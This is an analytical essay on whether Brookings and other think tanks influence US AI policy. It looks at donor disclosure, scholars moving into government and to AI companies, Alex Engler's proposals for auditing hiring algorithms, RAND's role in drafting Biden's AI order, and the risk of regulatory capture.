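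Scholars also have looser ties to companies. In December 2020 Nicol Turner Lee, the director of Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation, joined a national AI council alongside Microsoft. In Microsoft's announcement, *Industry leaders in tech, education and financial services join together* (2020), she raised bias and discrimination in AI. Her statement is slight evidence that scholars can work with companies and still criticise their technology, although general criticism does a company little harm.

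Still, there is a good case for hiring from think tanks. AI companies make decisions that affect national security and employment, and their engineers may know little about either. An industry body that drew its staff only from its members would also find it harder to win the trust of governments and academics. Recent appointments suggest that demand for outside expertise extends well beyond Brookings. Anthropic announced Korinek's appointment together with that of Matt Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School and former Google DeepMind research director, who will lead work on AI and the rule of law. In June 2026 OpenAI hired the policy scholar Dean Ball as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. These appointments don't show that experts keep their independence after they join.

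Companies commonly fund think tanks too. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among donors that gave the technology think tank more than $10,000 in its past fiscal year.

Disclosure is the other main defence. Brookings does not let companies give anonymously, and it has published information about its donors since 1983. A reader can find out that Google was a large donor in late 2023, but not exactly how much it gave or, from the list alone, what the money was for. In its list for late 2022, Brookings warned that some contributions might relate to the subjects of congressional hearings at which its scholars testified, but it did not identify which ones. It did not repeat the warning in its lists for late 2023 and late 2025. A reader also cannot tell from a donor list whether a scholar is hoping for a job.

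Alex Engler's work on hiring audits and mandatory disclosure is some evidence against a general softening at Brookings, though he is only one scholar. Both measures would place duties on companies, and he was a fellow there when Microsoft and Google were among its larger donors. A proper test would compare papers by scholars who had company funding or later took company jobs with papers on similar subjects by colleagues who had neither. The donor lists are not detailed enough for this because they do not match gifts to scholars or papers.

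## Do these moves show that Brookings influences AI policy?

Brookings called its scholars' government appointments "one of the most important ways that Brookings sustains its positive impact" in a news release about those who joined the Biden administration, last updated in April 2022. That statement combines three claims: that Brookings people get government jobs, that they take Brookings ideas with them, and that policy changes as a result. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but much less for the other two.

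### Counting the appointments

The release names 20 experts from the Foreign Policy program, but the total depends on who counts as a Brookings expert and what counts as a government job. In their latest Brookings roles, 11 of the 20 were nonresident, eight were resident and one was a visiting fellow. The nonresident experts had their main jobs elsewhere. Madelyn Creedon became vice chair of an advisory board to the energy secretary, which is not a staff job, and the release lists Tamara Cofman Wittes only as a nominee.

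| Who counts | Number |
|---|---|
| All the Foreign Policy experts in the release | 20 |
| The same group without the advisory board member and the nominee | 18 |
| Experts whose latest Brookings role was resident | 8 |
| Experts whose latest role was at the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology | 8 |
| Experts whose new job title referred to technology or emerging capabilities | 2 |
| Resident experts with such a title | 1 |

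The two people whose new jobs covered technology were Tarun Chhabra, at the NSC, and Leah Dreyfuss, who became special assistant to the Defense Department official in charge of emerging capabilities. Only Dreyfuss came from a resident job at Brookings. Chhabra had been working at Georgetown's CSET since 2019, though Brookings counted him as a nonresident fellow until 2021.

The name of a scholar's center does not reliably show what they work on. Jeffrey Feltman, for example, came from the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology and became special envoy for the Horn of Africa. The release also predates Alex Engler's and Jessica Brandt's moves. Including them, four people moved into government work that clearly involved technology, over almost three years.

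Other think tanks make similar claims. The day after Biden's inauguration, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy, published its own list, congratulating nine experts and alumni and two members of its board (CNAS 2021). Victoria Nuland and Avril Haines are on both lists. Nuland was a nonresident fellow at Brookings in 2017 and 2018, ran CNAS from 2018 to 2019, and then returned to Brookings as a nonresident until 2021. Haines sat on the CNAS board and had been a nonresident fellow at Brookings. The two lists have 31 entries but only 29 people, so adding the think tanks' totals would count these two appointments twice.

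CNAS gave more information about the ideas its people might take with them. For example, it noted that Susanna Blume, who was joining the Pentagon, had led a series of 25 papers meant to inform the 2022 defense strategy. A researcher could compare those papers with the strategy. Brookings' release describes each person's affiliation but names no publications that could be compared with policy in this way.

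### The selection effect

Governments may hire a Brookings scholar for expertise, political loyalty or connections that the person would have had without Brookings. This selection effect also applies to Brookings' own hiring, because Brookings recruits people who already have government experience. Chhabra, for example, had worked at the NSC before he joined Brookings in 2017. When a former official joins a think tank and later returns to government, the earlier government job may explain both later ones.

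Brookings deserves credit for an appointment only if the expert would not have got the job without it. If the Biden administration would have hired 15 of the 20 experts anyway, Brookings made the difference in five cases, but its list would look the same whatever the number. Nobody knows the real number. One way to estimate it would be to compare how often Brookings fellows and people who narrowly missed a fellowship entered government. That would require records of unsuccessful applicants, which think tanks have little reason to publish.

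The same problem affects ideas. A president who wants stricter AI rules will tend to hire scholars who already favor them, and may well have adopted those rules without the scholars. Party allegiance probably strengthens this tendency. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Furnas and others, which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties used largely different scientific papers. Both sides cited only 5 percent of the papers.

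Under President Trump, OSTP hired an AI adviser from a different think tank, Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI, Emerging Tech Advisor*. Brookings says its Foreign Policy scholars have served every president since Franklin D. Roosevelt at the NSC, the State Department or the Defense Department. This is good evidence that Brookings has had access to both parties, but it doesn't show that the access was equal or that it extended to AI.

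Brookings' October 2026 study of former chief AI officers found that overseeing AI at a federal agency mostly reinforces an existing career. This fits the selection effect, since a few years at a think tank may not change someone's direction either. The comparison is loose, because running AI at an agency is very different from writing about it.

The study did start with people who had held a particular job and then looked at where they went, which is the right order. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, which Beaty (2026) wrote for the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, starts instead with people who went to AI companies. It lists 98 former senior Biden staff who joined companies in the AI industry, a category broad enough to include Amazon and Meta. Without the number who went elsewhere, nobody can tell whether AI companies hired an unusual share of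 former senior Biden staff.

### Testing one proposal

Engler's work on hiring software allows a closer test, because he made specific proposals well before he entered government. He urged the EEOC in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (March 2021) to prepare to audit hiring algorithms and revise its guidelines on how employers select staff. He also suggested that the Labor Department could allow federal contracts with hiring-software companies only if they had compelling evidence that their results were unbiased.

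If the government later did something similar, that alone would not prove he had caused it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist whom Tran and colleagues cite, makes this point about companies when he argues that a rule matching a group's preferences does not prove the group captured the regulator. The order of events and whether there were rival advocates also matter.

Others were working on the same issues as Engler. He wrote that the EEOC appeared to have started work on such audits in late 2016, and that ten senators had recently asked the agency about its power to investigate firms that build hiring algorithms. He credited one of his main criticisms of the guidelines to two researchers, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas. The guidelines let a company defend a discriminatory tool by showing that it predicts job performance, which Raghavan and Barocas had argued is too easy for software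 designed to make predictions. That spring, the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa also argued for audits in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (Ajunwa, 2021).

Civil rights groups were also pressing the government. In July 2021, several wrote to the heads of the EEOC, the Labor Department and its contractor compliance office about technology and hiring discrimination, according to Upturn's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination*. Jenny Yang, who ran the contractor office, did not need Engler to introduce her to the subject. In testimony that the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats published, she had described efforts to make hiring algorithms fair and cited an October 2016 EEOC hearing on big data.

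The EEOC announced an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness on October 28, 2021, about seven months after Engler's paper, which it said was meant to ensure that hiring tools comply with civil rights law (EEOC 2021). In 2022 it issued guidance on hiring software and disability. Engler explained in Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities* that the guidance encouraged applicants to file a discrimination charge if they felt an algorithm had treated them unfairly. This approach depends on individuals to notice a problem and complain, whereas Engler had wanted the agency to be able to inspect the software itself.

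At an EEOC hearing in January 2023, the agency's chair said it had been examining these issues "since at least 2016", according to the transcript, *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023). In his written statement, *Testimony of Alex C. Engler*, Engler praised the disability guidance. He also urged the agency to hire data scientists and algorithmic auditors, and to use its investigations to audit AI systems. Nearly two years after his paper, the government had moved toward his position but had not adopted his central proposal. He was still at Brookings, so his later White House job cannot explain the progress up to that point. His research might have contributed to it, since the agency was at least willing to hear from him.

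Engler published his most ambitious plan in August 2023, shortly before he left Brookings. *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* proposed letting agencies demand data and code from companies and set binding rules for algorithms that affect access to jobs, credit, education or health care. Engler noted that the EEOC still could not directly enforce discrimination law against a vendor for developing and selling a biased tool. The plan required new legislation, so he could not enact it from his White House job.

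President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. In it, he named hiring first among the areas where AI had deepened discrimination, and told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on AI and discrimination in hiring. This is the closest match to Engler's 2021 paper, although guidance is weaker than a condition on contracts, and civil rights groups had already written to the office responsible for contractors. Engler probably joined OSTP in the four weeks before the signing, or after it. The order's section on safety also uses the word "auditing", a term Engler uses, but the passage has little to do with him because it is mainly about dangerous AI abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

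Three months later, the White House reported on what agencies had done. Its highlights included safety-test reports from developers of the most powerful systems, risk assessments for critical infrastructure and a drive to recruit data scientists, but not audits of hiring software. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* says his budget office kept several Biden-era structures, including chief AI officers and public inventories of how agencies use AI. These structures concern the government's own use of AI, while Engler's proposals were mostly about private companies.

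By this test, Brookings therefore deserves some credit for taking part in a debate that changed policy, but almost none for the effect of Engler's move. But the test covers only one subject, and Engler could have had more influence on international AI policy at the NSC, where much of the work is confidential.

### Evidence from other think tanks

There is stronger evidence of influence for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's AI order, mainly for the section on safety and security (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial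 recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz opposed the order and spent much of his letter accusing the Biden administration of censorship. Even so, drafts and an acknowledgement from the organisation's president are much better evidence of influence than a list of appointments. His other argument, that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's Senate testimony, was weaker. The official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, and if RAND was already helping the White House by then, the official could have recommended measures that were already in the draft.

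RAND also did this work from outside government. A count of people who changed jobs would leave out that work and any similar help that Brookings scholars gave.

Documents can also show how a think tank expert entered the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) used records from a Freedom of Information Act request to trace the hiring of Ben Buchanan. Matheny, who founded CSET before he led RAND, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Buchanan, then director of a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. The October 2023 OSTP staff list that omits Engler still includes Buchanan.

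The newspaper was concerned about CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

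Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but did not report one. It cautioned that the ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors had dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

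The records are good evidence of who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but weak evidence that a donor shaped the export controls. The government eventually covered his salary, and a company can support a policy without having inspired it. Brookings could claim some credit for the same policy because Chhabra led work on export controls at the NSC, but he had come from CSET too.

A similar request might show how Engler entered OSTP and what he worked on there. It would not work for his second White House job, at the NSC, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the NSC.

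### Influence without a change of job

Think tanks can also send their research directly to regulators. When a US agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite and consider public comments. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each cited. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many.

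More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Of these commenters, 38 made 55 percent of all such citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organisations. A research group can therefore repeatedly put its work before an agency without placing anyone there.

The study measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. Love, whose research Tran and colleagues also cite, studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to explain why they rejected it, which helps them defend the rule in court. A government document that cites Brookings would therefore be evidence that officials had read its work, but not that they had followed it.

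Much of the worry about AI policy is about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources and know more about the technology than regulators do. The paper also cites a review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who explained that agencies often rely on people from the industry they regulate, which creates a risk of bias.

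On that argument, hiring from Brookings could reduce the danger, because an agency with its own experts depends less on companies for information. The advantage is smaller if those experts expect to work for the companies later. Dardari (2026), writing for the Revolving Door Project in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argued that the industry hires former officials to obtain lax regulation and government contracts. Chhabra's move from the NSC to Anthropic fits the pattern she criticised, but his career is not good evidence for her explanation because he had worked on tighter export controls.

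### What the departures cost Brookings

If appointments give Brookings influence, it also loses staff to them. AIET lost its director, Chris Meserole, and its policy director, Brandt, within a few months in late 2023. Engler, who worked in a different Brookings center, left at around the same time. Brookings announced Elham Tabassi as AIET's next director on January 30, 2025, and she started that March, more than 16 months after the AI companies announced Meserole's new job.

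The timing was unfortunate because Brookings named no new permanent director for AIET while Biden's AI order was in force, just when federal agencies were working out how to apply it. Biden signed the order five days after the announcement about Meserole, and Trump revoked it ten days before the one about Tabassi. Other Brookings centers could still publish on AI, but AIET's role is to connect them.

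A think tank can make up for some of this loss if its scholars come back with a better understanding of government. Engler and Brandt instead went to the University of Pennsylvania and the Council on Foreign Relations, which now benefit from what they learned in office. Brookings did gain government experience from Tabassi, who joined after 25 years as a civil servant. Its record of scholars being appointed to government may also help it recruit others who hope to work in the White House, though they are the most likely to leave.
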